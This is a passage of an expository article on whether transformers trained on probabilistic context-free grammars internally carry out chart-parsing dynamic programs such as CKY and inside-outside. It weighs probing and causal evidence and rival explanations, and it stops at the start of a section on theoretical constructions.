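# Do transformers implement dynamic programming internally? Evidence, methods and objections for parsing-like algorithms in language models

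## Context-free grammars, chart parsing and transformers

A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that produces strings of symbols and gives each string a tree structure. Linguists use such grammars to model sentences, and computer scientists use them to define programming languages. Parsing means finding the tree for a given string. The textbook method for ambiguous grammars is dynamic programming, in which the parser analyses every short stretch of the string, stores the results in a table, and combines them to analyse longer stretches.

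Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, receive neither a grammar nor a table. They learn by predicting hidden or upcoming words. Transformers trained on strings from ambiguous artificial grammars can still become very good at completing them, and researchers have looked inside these models for traces of the textbook method. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) suggests that GPT-2-type models carry out something like dynamic programming. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar view of BERT-type models, and *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) treats the point as settled by earlier work. Judging these claims requires knowing what the algorithms store and which stored items a given prediction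 needs. A grammar with eight rules is enough to show both.

### Grammars, trees and probabilities

A context-free grammar (CFG) has two kinds of symbol: terminals, which are the words that appear in finished strings, and nonterminals, which stand for phrases and appear only in intermediate steps. Each rule replaces a single nonterminal, written to the left of an arrow, with the sequence of symbols to the right. Generation begins from one designated nonterminal, usually S. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a small fragment of English: NP → Det Nominal, Nominal → Noun, Det → a, Noun → flight. Replacing one symbol at a time, starting from NP (noun phrase), yields "a flight". The sequence of replacements is called a derivation. A parse tree shows the derivation as a diagram, with each symbol above the symbols that replaced it.

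The grammar is "context-free" because a rule can apply to its nonterminal regardless of the symbols on either side. Dynamic programming depends on this property. Once a parser has found that "a flight" can be an NP, it can reuse that result in every larger analysis that has an NP in that position.

Most of the algorithms below require Chomsky normal form, in which each rule rewrites a nonterminal as either two nonterminals or one word. Conversion is easy; for example, A → B C D becomes A → B E and E → C D, where E is a new symbol. The converted grammar generates the same strings but gives them different trees, a relation that Jurafsky and Martin call weak equivalence. A learner that sees only strings therefore cannot tell which of two weakly equivalent grammars produced them.

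A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) attaches a probability to each rule, and the probabilities of all rules for the same nonterminal sum to one. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its trees. Nowak and Cotterell (2023) note in *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities* that a grammar can meet these conditions and still lose some probability to infinite trees. The algorithms assume that this doesn't happen.

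The running example is this PCFG, in which every rule without a number has probability 1:

- S → X C (0.5)
- S → D Y (0.5)
- X → A B
- Y → B C
- A → a
- B → b
- C → c
- D → d

The grammar generates two sentences, each with probability 0.5. "abc" has the tree [S [X [A a] [B b]] [C c]], and "dbc" has the tree [S [D d] [Y [B b] [C c]]]. Both sentences end in "bc", but "b" and "c" form a phrase only in "dbc".

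### Ambiguity, and grammars built to have it

Groucho Marx's line "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" has two parse trees. The phrase "in my pajamas" attaches to "elephant" in one and to "shot" in the other. This is global (or structural) ambiguity, meaning that both trees cover the whole sentence and you can't tell from the wording which is intended.

A string is locally ambiguous when part of it allows several analyses and only the wider context can rule some of them out. In the running example, "bc" always fits the rule Y → B C, but whether it is a Y depends on the word before it. Each of the two sentences has exactly one complete tree, so the grammar is locally ambiguous but globally unambiguous. Parley's example from English is subject-verb agreement, where the nouns nearest the verb can suggest the wrong verb form, but a parse of the full sentence identifies the real subject.

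Many familiar formal languages have little local ambiguity. A parser can match brackets greedily, for example, because a closing bracket always belongs with the nearest open one. Allen-Zhu and Li put Python in the same class. They also set aside an English grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of sentences with hand-corrected parse trees. Its sentences average 28 tokens, its rules are not very ambiguous locally, and GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 parameters learn it well. A model could succeed on such languages without a table of stored analyses, so Allen-Zhu and Li designed harder grammars.

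Those grammars are layered, which means that their symbols fall into a fixed number of levels and each rule rewrites a symbol of one level into symbols of the next. Allen-Zhu and Li's main family has seven levels, including the root and the terminals, and each rule has two or three symbols on its right-hand side. Six rounds of rewriting turn the root into a string, so no string exceeds 3⁶ = 729 symbols. The hard versions have only three symbols at each level below the root. Having fewer symbols makes a grammar harder because the same ones recur in many rules, so a short sequence reveals little about its parent. The layering also makes positions easy to label. A nonterminal boundary is a position where a phrase of a given level ends, and one position can be a boundary for several levels at once, just as the last word of a sentence also ends its last clause and its last phrase.

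Parley's grammars are also layered, and a parameter *f* sets how much local ambiguity they have. Each parent symbol has randomly drawn rules, some with two children and some with three, and *f* is the fraction of all possible pairs and triples that the grammar uses. If (a, b, c) is the right-hand side of a three-child rule, then with probability *f* the pair (a, b) is also the right-hand side of a two-child rule, in which case the first two symbols of the triple look like a phrase of their own. Because rules can have two or three children, even three rounds of rewriting allow 1,872 different tree shapes.

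The running grammar is not layered, since C appears both directly under S and one step further down, under Y.

### Dynamic programming and the CKY chart

Trying every tree is impractical for all but short strings. A string of 20 words has 1,767,263,190 binary bracketings, even before phrases are labeled, but only 210 spans (contiguous stretches identified by their start and end). Dynamic programming exploits this difference by storing answers to subproblems in a table and using a rule to compute each new answer from those already there. Allen-Zhu and Li call these two components storage and recurrent formula. The algorithm analyzes a phrase only once, even if it appears in a million trees, and reuses the result without going through those trees one by one.

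For parsing, the subproblem is whether a given nonterminal can generate a given span. The table is the chart, and each answer in it is a chart entry. By convention the positions are the gaps between the words, so "abc" becomes 0 a 1 b 2 c 3, and "bc" is the span from 1 to 3. The CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger (some authors write CYK), starts with the single words. A nonterminal A goes into the cell for a one-word span if the grammar has a rule that rewrites A as that word. For longer spans the recurrence is:

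$$A \in T[i,j] \iff \text{there are a rule } A \to B\,C \text{ and a } k \text{ with } i<k<j,\; B \in T[i,k],\; C \in T[k,j].$$

A covers the span if the span splits into a B followed by a C and some rule joins B and C into an A. The string belongs to the language if S ends up in the cell for the whole string.

On "abc", the one-word cells receive A, B and C. The cell for "ab" receives X, built from A and B, and the cell for "bc" receives Y, built from B and C. The whole string can be cut in two places. Cutting after "a" leaves A and Y, which no rule joins. Cutting after "ab" leaves X and C, which S → X C joins, so S goes into the top cell and the algorithm accepts the string.

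The Y over "bc" is valid for that span, so it stays in the chart even though it belongs to no complete parse of "abc". Such an entry is an off-tree entry. CKY cannot avoid producing these entries because it works from the bottom up and fills in the cell for "bc" without using any information about "a".

A string of *n* words has on the order of *n*² spans, each span has up to *n* − 1 places to cut, and the algorithm tries every rule at each cut. Its running time therefore grows with the cube of the string's length, multiplied by the number of rules. A grammar in normal form can have up to |N|³ rules with two nonterminals on the right, where |N| is the number of nonterminals, and this gives the bound *O*(*n*³|N|³) that Nowak and Cotterell state. A string of 300 symbols, a typical length in the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li, has about 4.5 million combinations of span and cut. Some parsers beat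 the cubic bound by using fast matrix multiplication, but Nowak and Cotterell note that these parsers are of little practical use.

The chart can be filled in different orders, as long as the parts of each span are filled before the span itself. Nowak and Cotterell's pseudocode goes by length, finishing all two-word spans before any three-word span. Jurafsky and Martin's version goes word by word, filling every span that ends at the current word, from shortest to longest, before reading the next word.

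As described, CKY only recognises strings. To recover trees, the parser stores pointers from each entry to the entries that produced it, and keeps a separate version of an entry for each way of building it. The chart then represents all the parses without choosing among them. For example, Jurafsky and Martin's chart for "Book the flight through Houston" has three versions of S in the top cell, one for each way their grammar can attach "through Houston".

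### Inside, outside and posterior

Choosing among analyses takes probabilities. The inside probability of a nonterminal A over a span is the probability that A, once it is there to be rewritten, generates exactly the words of that span. Its recurrence is the CKY recurrence with sums and products in place of "there is" and "and":

$$I(A,i,j)=\sum_{A\to B\,C}P(A\to B\,C)\sum_{k=i+1}^{j-1}I(B,i,k)\,I(C,k,j).$$

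For a single word, *I* is the probability of the rule that rewrites A as that word. For S over the full string, *I* is the probability of the sentence. In the example, X over "ab" and Y over "bc" each have inside probability 1, and S over "abc" has 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5.

Inside probabilities take no account of context, which is why Y scores as highly as X. The outside probability supplies what is missing. It is the probability that S generates everything to the left of the span, then an A, then everything to the right of the span. Lari and Young (1990), in *The estimation of stochastic context-free grammars using the Inside-Outside algorithm*, compute it from the top down. The base case gives S over the whole string the value 1 and every other nonterminal there the value 0. For a smaller span, A must be either the left child or the right child of some parent B, and the recurrence has one term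 for each case:

$$O(A,i,j)=\sum_{B\to A\,C}P(B\to A\,C)\sum_{k=j+1}^{n}O(B,i,k)\,I(C,j,k)\;+\sum_{B\to C\,A}P(B\to C\,A)\sum_{k=0}^{i-1}O(B,k,j)\,I(C,k,i).$$

Each term multiplies the outside probability of the parent by the probability of the rule and the inside probability of the sibling. The outside pass therefore has to run after the inside pass. Together they form the inside-outside algorithm, which Lari and Young credit to Baker (1979).

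Y over "bc" has outside probability 0. Its only possible parent is S, by the rule S → D Y, which requires a sibling D over "a". No rule rewrites D as "a", so that sibling has inside probability 0. X over "ab" has outside probability 0.5, which is the product of the outside probability of its parent S (1), the probability of the rule (0.5) and the inside probability of its sibling C over "c" (1).

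Inside times outside is the joint probability that the grammar generates this sentence and that the given nonterminal covers the given span in the tree. Dividing by the probability of the sentence gives the posterior of the chart entry, that is, the probability that the entry belongs to the tree, given the words:

$$P(A \text{ covers } (i,j)\mid \text{sentence})=\frac{I(A,i,j)\,O(A,i,j)}{I(S,0,n)}.$$

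Zhao and colleagues use the name "marginal probability" for the product before the division. Within one sentence the two differ only by a constant factor, but across sentences they are different quantities. For "abc" the values are:

| Span | Nonterminal | Inside | Outside | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a | D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| c | C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
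| ab | X | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| bc | Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| abc | S | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The D over "a" fails for the opposite reason to the Y over "bc". The surrounding context allows a D there, but D cannot produce "a". Parley describes the outside pass as cleaning up the spurious nonterminals that the inside pass has found, and the row for Y shows an example.

Researchers first used Baker's algorithm to learn grammars from strings. They used the posteriors to estimate how often each rule had applied, then adjusted its probability accordingly. Lari and Young tried this on 200 palindromes over two letters. The learned grammar correctly classified all 100 test strings, half of which were palindromes. A hidden Markov model (a finite-state model that cannot nest phrases) with about as many parameters classified 53 correctly.

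### Hiding a word

If the first word of "abc" is hidden, leaving "_ b c", the list of sentences shows that the missing word is equally likely to be "a" or "d". The chart gives the same result. Because the hidden position accepts any word, every nonterminal that can rewrite as a single word gets inside probability 1 there. A over the gap joins B to make X, and X joins C to make S, with probability 0.5. D over the gap joins the Y over "bc" to make S, also with probability 0.5. The probability of seeing some word followed by "bc" is therefore 1, and "a" and "d" each account for half of it.

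The string "bc" has not changed, and Y's inside probability is still 1, but its outside probability, and therefore its posterior, has risen from 0 to 0.5. A parser that had discarded Y would find no route from D to S, predict "a" with certainty, and be wrong about half the time.

The table's outside column already contains the answer, because the outside probability of a one-word span does not depend on the word in it. For the first position, this probability is 0.5 for both A and D. In general, the probability that a hidden word is *w* is proportional to the sum, over all nonterminals A, of the outside probability of A at that position times the probability of the rule A → *w*. To compute the 0.5 for D, the algorithm used the inside probability of Y over "bc", so predicting a word from the rest of the sentence can require an entry that is not part of the full sentence's parse tree. Zhao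 and colleagues prove that inside-outside is optimal for predicting masked words in strings generated by a PCFG.

### Predicting the next word

Models of the GPT type predict each word from the words before it, and here the chart of a finished sentence does not suffice. Jelinek and Lafferty, in *Computation of the Probability of Initial Substring Generation by Stochastic Context-Free Grammars*, set out the problem in 1991 for speech recognition, where words also arrive one at a time. The probability that the next word is *v* is a ratio:

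$$P(v\mid w_1\ldots w_k)=\frac{P(S\Rightarrow w_1\ldots w_k\,v\ldots)}{P(S\Rightarrow w_1\ldots w_k\ldots)}.$$

The dots stand for any continuation, including none. The numerator and denominator are prefix probabilities, each the total probability of all sentences that begin with a given prefix. For most grammars, each is a sum over infinitely many completions.

The difference from CKY appears after two words. For "ab", the CKY chart contains A, B and X. The cell for the whole string has no S because "ab" is not a sentence, so the inside probability of S is 0. The prefix probability of "ab" is 0.5, because half of all sentences begin with "ab". The prefix probability of "abc" is also 0.5, so the next word is "c" with probability 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. A chart of inside probabilities alone doesn't give the prefix probability or the next-word probability.

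Jelinek and Lafferty's algorithm gets them without listing completions. Consider any tree whose sentence begins with the given prefix. Phrases that lie wholly beyond the prefix can take any form, and the probabilities of all their forms add up to 1, so they drop out of the calculation. What remains is a string of completed phrases followed by one phrase that the prefix has only begun. Writing π for the prefix probability of a nonterminal over a span, the recurrence is:

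$$\pi(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\xi(B\,C\mid A)\sum_{k=i+1}^{j-1}I(B,i,k)\,\pi(C,k,j).$$

The formula for π closely resembles the inside recurrence, with two changes. The right-hand part only needs to begin with the remaining words, so π replaces *I*. And ξ(B C | A) replaces the probability of a single rule. It is the total probability of all the ways in which repeatedly rewriting A at its left edge can make B and C the two leftmost symbols. There may be infinitely many such ways, as with Jurafsky and Martin's rule Nominal → Nominal Noun, which can apply to its own output indefinitely. The sum is a geometric series of matrices, so a single matrix inversion computes it in advance. For "ab", the relevant chain is S → X C followed by X → A B, so ξ(A B | S) is 0.5. The word "a" completes A, the word "b" begins B, and the product is 0.5, which matches the value found by inspection.

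The algorithm takes about twice as much computation as the inside pass, and its running time is still cubic in the input length. Jelinek and Lafferty show that one run for each nonterminal is enough, rather than one for every word in the vocabulary. Nowak and Cotterell later reduced the dependence on grammar size, from *O*(*n*³|N|³ + |N|⁴) to *O*(*n*²|N|³ + *n*³|N|²), by storing more intermediate sums.

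*An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities* (Stolcke, 1993) computes the same quantities by extending Earley's parser. That parser reads from left to right and keeps, for each position, a list of partly completed rules, each with a dot marking how much of the rule has been matched. Prediction adds the rules that could expand the symbol after a dot. Scanning moves a dot past a word that matches the input. Completion moves a dot past a nonterminal once its phrase has ended. The method gives the prefix probability as soon as the parser has read the prefix, and it does not require the grammar to be in normal form.

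On "abc" this parser behaves differently from CKY. It starts by predicting both rules for S, and therefore either an A or a D as the first phrase. The word "a" completes the A, but the entry for S → D Y does not advance. The parser therefore never predicts a Y, and the Y over "bc" never enters its chart. Jelinek and Lafferty's algorithm, which builds on the bottom-up chart, computes that entry as soon as it has to extend the string beyond "c". Both algorithms are exact dynamic programs that assign the same probability to every next word, but they differ in whether they compute this off-tree entry.

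Predicting the last word of a sentence of known length falls between the two tasks. The context comes only from the left, but just one word is missing, so there are no open-ended completions to sum over. Inside-outside therefore applies directly, with the last position hidden. Parley trains transformers on this task partly for that reason.

### What a transformer has to work with

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in natural text and single terminals in the artificial grammars. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector for every position, called the hidden state of that position at that layer. The model computes a probability for every possible token from a hidden state of the last layer.

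Information moves between positions by attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head at position *i* gives a weight to every position *j* that it may read. It then collects a weighted sum of what it finds there:

$$v_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,V h_j,$$

where *h_j* is the hidden state at position *j*, *V* is a matrix fixed by training, and the weights *a_ij* depend on how well the states at *i* and *j* match by a criterion that the head has also learned. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Attention is thus the only step in which one position reads from another. In a chart algorithm the corresponding step is the look-up, when the parser combines an entry that ends at some position with an entry that begins there.

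GPT-type models are causal, meaning that each position can read only itself and earlier positions, and they learn to predict the next token at every position. BERT-type models read in both directions and learn to restore masked tokens. In a causal model given "abc", the hidden state at "b" can carry the information that "ab" forms an X, but nothing about "bc", because that position cannot read "c". Allen-Zhu and Li make the same point about their grammars, where the first symbol of a phrase and the symbols before it are not enough to determine every phrase to which that symbol belongs. In a masked model, any position can in principle reflect the full context, as the inside-outside algorithm requires.

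A transformer's size also limits the chart parsing it can do. The small version of GPT-2 and the standard BERT both have 12 layers, with 12 heads in each and hidden states of 768 numbers. A string of 300 symbols has 45,150 spans but only 300 positions, so a transformer that kept a complete chart would have to store the entries for many spans in each hidden state. The number of layers is also fixed, whereas CKY, working by span length, needs one round for each length up to that of the string. Zhao and colleagues' direct translation of inside-outside into a transformer uses one layer per span length in each of the two passes, or about 50 layers for an average Penn Treebank sentence of 25 words.

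The conflict over depth is less of a problem for a layered grammar. Entries for one level depend only on entries for the level below, so the number of sequential steps equals the number of levels, however long the string. The grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li have six rounds of rewriting between root and terminals, so a bottom-up pass takes six rounds of combination whether the string has 100 symbols or 700.

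## What it would mean for a transformer to implement dynamic programming

A GPT-2-sized model has enough layers for six rounds of combination, but training need not fill them with a parser. To say that such a model "implements dynamic programming" can mean any of four things. From weakest to strongest:

- *Output claim*: the model's predicted probabilities match those of the dynamic program.
- *Storage claim*: the hidden states contain the program's intermediate answers, which for parsing are chart entries.
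- *Routing claim*: information moves between positions as the recurrence requires.
- *Causal claim*: changing an intermediate answer changes the later answers and the output as the algorithm predicts.

### Testing the four claims

Testing the output claim requires comparing the model's probabilities with the exact ones on new strings. The choice of strings matters more than their number. Where the next word depends only on the last few words, a chart parser and a list of common word sequences give the same predictions, so a match there is weak evidence of parsing. Strings are more informative when the probabilities for the next word depend on a distant phrase. Since no trained network matches the exact values perfectly, the experimenter has to set a tolerance beforehand. An error larger than that tolerance on the informative strings would refute the claim.

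Even if a transformer's outputs perfectly matched those of a dynamic program, that wouldn't show which algorithm it runs. Jelinek and Lafferty's method and Stolcke's assign the same probability to every next word but store different table entries. Zhao and colleagues prove that inside-outside is optimal for predicting masked words, but any algorithm that computes the same probabilities is equally optimal. Allen-Zhu and Li call their output results a "small step". They add that a transformer can run the dynamic program and reach the lowest possible loss, but that this doesn't settle much because 100,000 steps of ordinary training might produce a different transformer.

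To test the storage claim, a researcher trains a probe to predict, for example, whether an X covers the span from 0 to 2. The claim gains support if the probe is right on new strings, if the same kind of probe fails on an untrained network, and if the probe isn't doing the parsing itself. The last condition is easier to verify on longer spans. In the running example, Y over "bc" follows directly from the two words, so a probe that can combine two words will predict the Y whether or not the model computed it. A linear probe that finds nothing is weak evidence against storage, because the model might encode the entry nonlinearly. The evidence is strong when flexible probes also fail, at every layer and position where the entry could sit, on an entry that the model's correct predictions depend on.

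Successful probes are also limited as evidence, because a model can hold information that it does not use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) could read nesting depth from hidden states, but removing it had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when they blocked attention to the latest unclosed bracket.

Allen-Zhu and Li derive the routing claim from the location of the entries, which their probes find near the last word of each phrase. When a rule P → Q R applies, Q covers the span from *k* to *i* and R covers the span from *i* to *j*. The entry for Q is therefore near *i*, and the entry for R is near *j*. To build the entry for P, which also belongs near *j*, position *j* must read from position *i* in what they call a memory read.

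Generating text requires a second table of the symbols that can follow each prefix. If a P can begin after *i* words and a Q covers the span from *i* to *j*, then by the same rule an R can begin after *j* words. Position *j* again has to read from position *i*, but here these two positions are usually boundaries of different levels.

Attention that follows phrase boundaries as phrases grow and shrink would support the routing claim. It would show that information can pass between two positions, but not what that information is, because an attention weight doesn't reveal the content of the vector it multiplies. An experimenter could refute the claim by blocking every route from *i* to *j* and showing that the entry for P still forms at *j*. The block has to cover indirect routes, since information can move to a position in between at one layer and on to *j* at the next.

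The causal claim makes the most specific predictions. If the first word of "abc" is hidden, erasing the Y over "bc" from the hidden states should change the model's prediction from an even split between "a" and "d" to certainty about "a". If the last word is hidden instead, leaving "ab_", erasing the Y over the last two positions should have no effect, and the model should still predict "c". The second case is a control, because a crude intervention can damage the model and disturb both predictions. The claim fails if changing an entry that the algorithm relies on does not change the output. Causal abstraction, a formal framework for matching the variables of an algorithm to parts of a network, makes this comparison precise.

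The four claims are not strictly nested, because the causal claim can hold when the output claim fails. For example, a model could run the right procedure with slightly wrong rule probabilities.

### The correct tree or the full chart

The storage claim also depends on whether the model is supposed to store entries outside the correct tree. Allen-Zhu and Li probe for the entries on the correct tree, which they call the "backbone".

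The two options differ greatly in size. A string of 300 symbols has 45,150 spans, but its tree has at most 299 phrases of two or more symbols if each of these phrases has at least two parts. A transformer could store the backbone with about one entry per position.

Zhao and colleagues' exact constructions keep the full chart, with every inside and outside probability. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) also defines parsing as filling the full chart. Its illustration for an 11-word sentence shows the true tree's nonterminals alongside spurious ones.

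Allen-Zhu and Li argue that only the backbone is necessary. This is true for certifying a finished string, because the entries on its parse tree prove that the grammar generates it, but it is less clearly true for prediction. If a prefix allows two analyses, the exact next-word probabilities depend on both, even though later words will rule one out. The model can't restrict itself to the backbone at that point because the backbone depends on those later words.

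A probe for the correct tree cannot distinguish a model that keeps a full chart from one that keeps a single analysis, because both store that tree. Entries outside the correct tree are better evidence, but what they show depends on whether earlier or later words rule them out. Entries that earlier words rule out, like the Y over "bc" in "abc", occur in a CKY chart but not in an Earley parser's. Finding them would favour a bottom-up chart, but their absence would not rule out other dynamic programs. If only later words rule an entry out, any exact left-to-right predictor must keep the information in some form until those words arrive, and a model without it would not be running any of these programs.

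The quantity the probe predicts also matters. Zhao and colleagues train probes on marginal probabilities, which are the products of inside and outside probabilities. If a sentence has only one tree, every off-tree entry has a marginal probability of zero, so a perfect probe for marginals would recover the tree but provide no information about the rest of the chart. A probe for inside probabilities would have to distinguish valid off-tree entries from invalid ones.

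### One program, exponentially many implementations

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that there are at least $(n!)^{\Omega(n^2)}$ ways to run the dynamic program on a string of *n* words, where Ω means "at least proportional to". Most of this number comes from the innermost loop. There are roughly *n*² spans, and the algorithm can try the cuts in each one in any order. A span of 11 words has ten cuts, which can be tried in 3,628,800 orders. There are also at least $2^{\Omega(n)}$ ways to break three-symbol rules into two-symbol ones. They therefore call it "challenging", and later "nearly impossible", to identify the specific program that a transformer follows.

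Most of this variety is harmless. Changing the order of the cuts doesn't change the finished chart or the dependencies between its entries. An attention layer also sums over all positions at once, so there may be no order to identify. Breaking up the rules differently matters more because it changes which entries are stored. For A → B C D, one version stores an entry for B C and another stores one for C D. Researchers can avoid this problem by probing only for the grammar's original symbols.

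Some exact parsers differ more deeply than the estimate suggests. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete et al., 2026) describes one whose number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. It repeatedly splits the parse tree at a node that leaves pieces of at most about half the size. To do this, it uses "slashed items" alongside ordinary chart entries. A slashed item means that a nonterminal covers a span if a particular smaller phrase fills a gap in it. On "abc", the parser can establish S from three facts: an A covers "a", an X covers "ab" if an A covers "a", and an S covers "abc" if an X covers "ab". It never has to evaluate the entry for X over "ab" by itself, although that entry belongs to the backbone.

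With so many options, the claim that a model runs *some* dynamic program can become very hard to refute. If a probe doesn't find X, perhaps the model uses slashed items. If attention goes to unexpected positions, perhaps the model combines phrases in another order. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a version before the experiment and stating which entries the model stores, where it stores them and which ones it leaves out. An experiment can then refute the hypothesis that a model fills a bottom-up chart level by level, even if it doesn't refute a looser one.

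According to Allen-Zhu and Li, all implementations store the backbone and perform the memory reads that combine its entries. The parser with slashed items shows that this requirement is too strict for exact parsing in general, but a weaker one can still be tested. Any dynamic program for parsing saves answers about parts of the string, builds larger answers from them by the grammar's rules, and reuses each saved answer wherever it is relevant. This reuse distinguishes it from a procedure that works through complete trees one at a time. If two larger analyses share a phrase, altering the stored answer for that phrase should affect both, whatever the order of computation.

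### The rival explanations

Five other kinds of computation could produce some of the same evidence.

| Rival | What the model would compute | Prediction that separates it from chart parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Local pattern matching | The likeliest word given a window of nearby words | Changing a word outside the window has no effect, even where it changes the right answer |
| Shallow shortcut | The result of a step-by-step parser, in a few parallel layers and with intermediate quantities of its own | Accuracy drops on string lengths and frequencies that training did not cover |
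| Incremental parser with one or a few analyses | A left-to-right parse that drops the less likely readings | Continuations of a dropped reading get too little probability, and errors grow with the number of open readings |
| Belief propagation on a known tree | Exact probabilities of phrase labels, by messages along the edges of a tree of fixed shape | Entries exist only for the spans of that tree, and predictions fail when the tree shape varies |
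| Compressed summary of the prefix | A distribution over the states that the generating process could be in | Prefixes that leave the process in the same state get the same summary, whatever phrases they contain |

Allen-Zhu and Li use pattern matching to explain why their BERT-type models encode the highest levels of the grammar poorly. They suggest that a model may need only the 20 or so symbols around a masked symbol to fill it in, but they do not test this directly. The test in the table is simple to run on an artificial grammar because the experimenter can compute which distant changes alter the correct answer.

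*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of a shallow shortcut. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule, $q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t)$, so simulating it directly takes *T* steps for *T* symbols. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks that compute the same states with depth that grows more slowly than *T*. They focus on networks of moderate width to exclude pure memorisation.

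Their simplest example is parity, which asks whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. An automaton flips its state at each 1. A single transformer layer can instead count the 1s by attention and then look up whether the count is odd. For brackets with a limited nesting depth, there are transformers whose number of layers depends on neither the length of the string nor the number of automaton states. Layered grammars limit nesting depth in the same way. They also generate finitely many strings, so each has an automaton, though it may be gigantic.

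Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-like models of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata with strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best run exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But accuracy on parity fell when the share of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, and dropped sharply on longer strings. The look-up has no entry for a count that never occurred in training, which would explain both failures. The theory allows several incompatible shortcuts, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to know which ones their models learned.

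Success on unfamiliar lengths and frequencies would count against a shortcut of this kind, but failure would not show that a model lacks a chart, because transformers can also fail at positions they have not seen. Liu and colleagues reduced that problem by randomly shifting the positions during training, which improved accuracy on longer strings but did not make it perfect. Depth alone also cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, because a chart parser that handles one grammar level per layer is itself shallow. The hypotheses differ in which intermediate quantities the model computes.

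The rival to dynamic programming is a parser that reads from left to right and limits how many analyses it keeps. Incremental parsing can be exact, as in Earley's parser, but a parser with this limit can drop the correct analysis too early. In "The complex houses soldiers", a reader may take the first three words as a noun phrase until "soldiers" shows that "houses" is the verb. A parser that had dropped the verb reading would give "soldiers" too little probability. The limit may never show on a grammar that rarely leaves more than two readings open, so the test strings need more open readings than the supposed limit.

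Belief propagation matters because many experiments use grammars whose trees all have the same shape. If every rule in such a grammar has two children, words 1 and 2 always form a phrase, as do words 3 and 4, and no phrase consists of words 2 and 3 alone. The inside recurrence then considers only one way to split each phrase, and inside-outside reduces to passing messages up and down the tree. The two algorithms are the same computation on such data, so no result can distinguish them. Parley and colleagues point out that when the shape varies, the learner has to find out which span each phrase covers, and local ambiguity appears.

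The compressed summary is the hardest rival to separate, because a chart parser could produce one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on strings from hidden Markov models. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a belief state η, a probability for each state that the process could be in, and updates it after each symbol *x*:

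$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Entry (*i*, *j*) of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The denominator makes the new beliefs sum to one. For a process with three states, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern in a triangle. Shai and colleagues recovered that pattern from the model's 64-dimensional hidden states with a linear map.

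Shai and colleagues also used a process in which different belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the model's representations followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The model therefore kept information about the future that was not needed to predict the next symbol. For this process, the pattern appeared only when they combined the hidden states of all layers, so a search of the last layer alone would have missed it.

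None of these strings came from a context-free grammar, but the idea applies to such grammars too. When a grammar generates a sentence from left to right, its state is the list of symbols it still has to expand. In the running example, both "ab" and "db" leave only a C to expand, so their belief states are identical. A chart, however, contains an X after "ab" but not after "db". If a model's later computations depend on that difference, the model stores more than the belief state. Merely finding the difference in a hidden state would be weaker evidence, because the model may carry incidental traces of the earlier words. Finding belief states would not rule out a chart, because they are a result of inference, and an exact prefix parser has to do equivalent work to predict the next word.

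### From "dynamic programming-like" to "implement"

In the 2023 preprint of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that GPT models learn their grammars by implementing a "dynamic programming-like" algorithm. They say it is nearly impossible to identify the specific program, but end the same section by claiming "strong evidence" that the models "largely mimic" dynamic programming, whichever program they use. However, the evidence consists of outputs, backbone probes and attention patterns, which bear on the output, storage and routing claims.

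Two papers at a 2026 machine-learning conference state the finding more firmly. Jerad and colleagues write that Allen-Zhu and Li show "via probing" that transformers "simulate a dynamic program" and implement memory reads to combine its results. They thus describe a tendency to attend to the right positions as an operation that the model performs. They describe Zhao and colleagues' finding more mildly, saying that transformers "encode the syntactic information relevant for" the inside-outside algorithm. Parley and colleagues cite both earlier works as showing that transformers "approximately implement the inside algorithm".

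The last version changes both the content of the claim and its confidence, because it names one algorithm. The inside algorithm fills the full chart, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li probed for phrase labels and boundaries on the correct tree. Zhao and colleagues probed for marginal probabilities, which include the outside pass, and took only the highest value among the nonterminals for each span. Neither target is an inside probability. Zhao and colleagues concluded from those probes that training on masked words "may incentivize" a model to approximate the inside-outside algorithm.

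Both 2026 papers cite the 2025 journal version of Allen-Zhu and Li's work, so some of the differences from the preprint's wording could come from that version. A stronger claim about the inside algorithm would still require measuring its entries, and saying that a transformer "implements" the algorithm would require intervening on them.

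## What transformers can compute in principle: constructions and limits

Zhao and colleagues prove that a transformer with hand-picked weights can run the inside-outside algorithm exactly. Their construction specifies where the network stores each chart entry and how it computes each step of the recurrence. The network is far larger than BERT, which leaves open how small and how shallow a parsing transformer can be.

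### Inside-outside in attention heads

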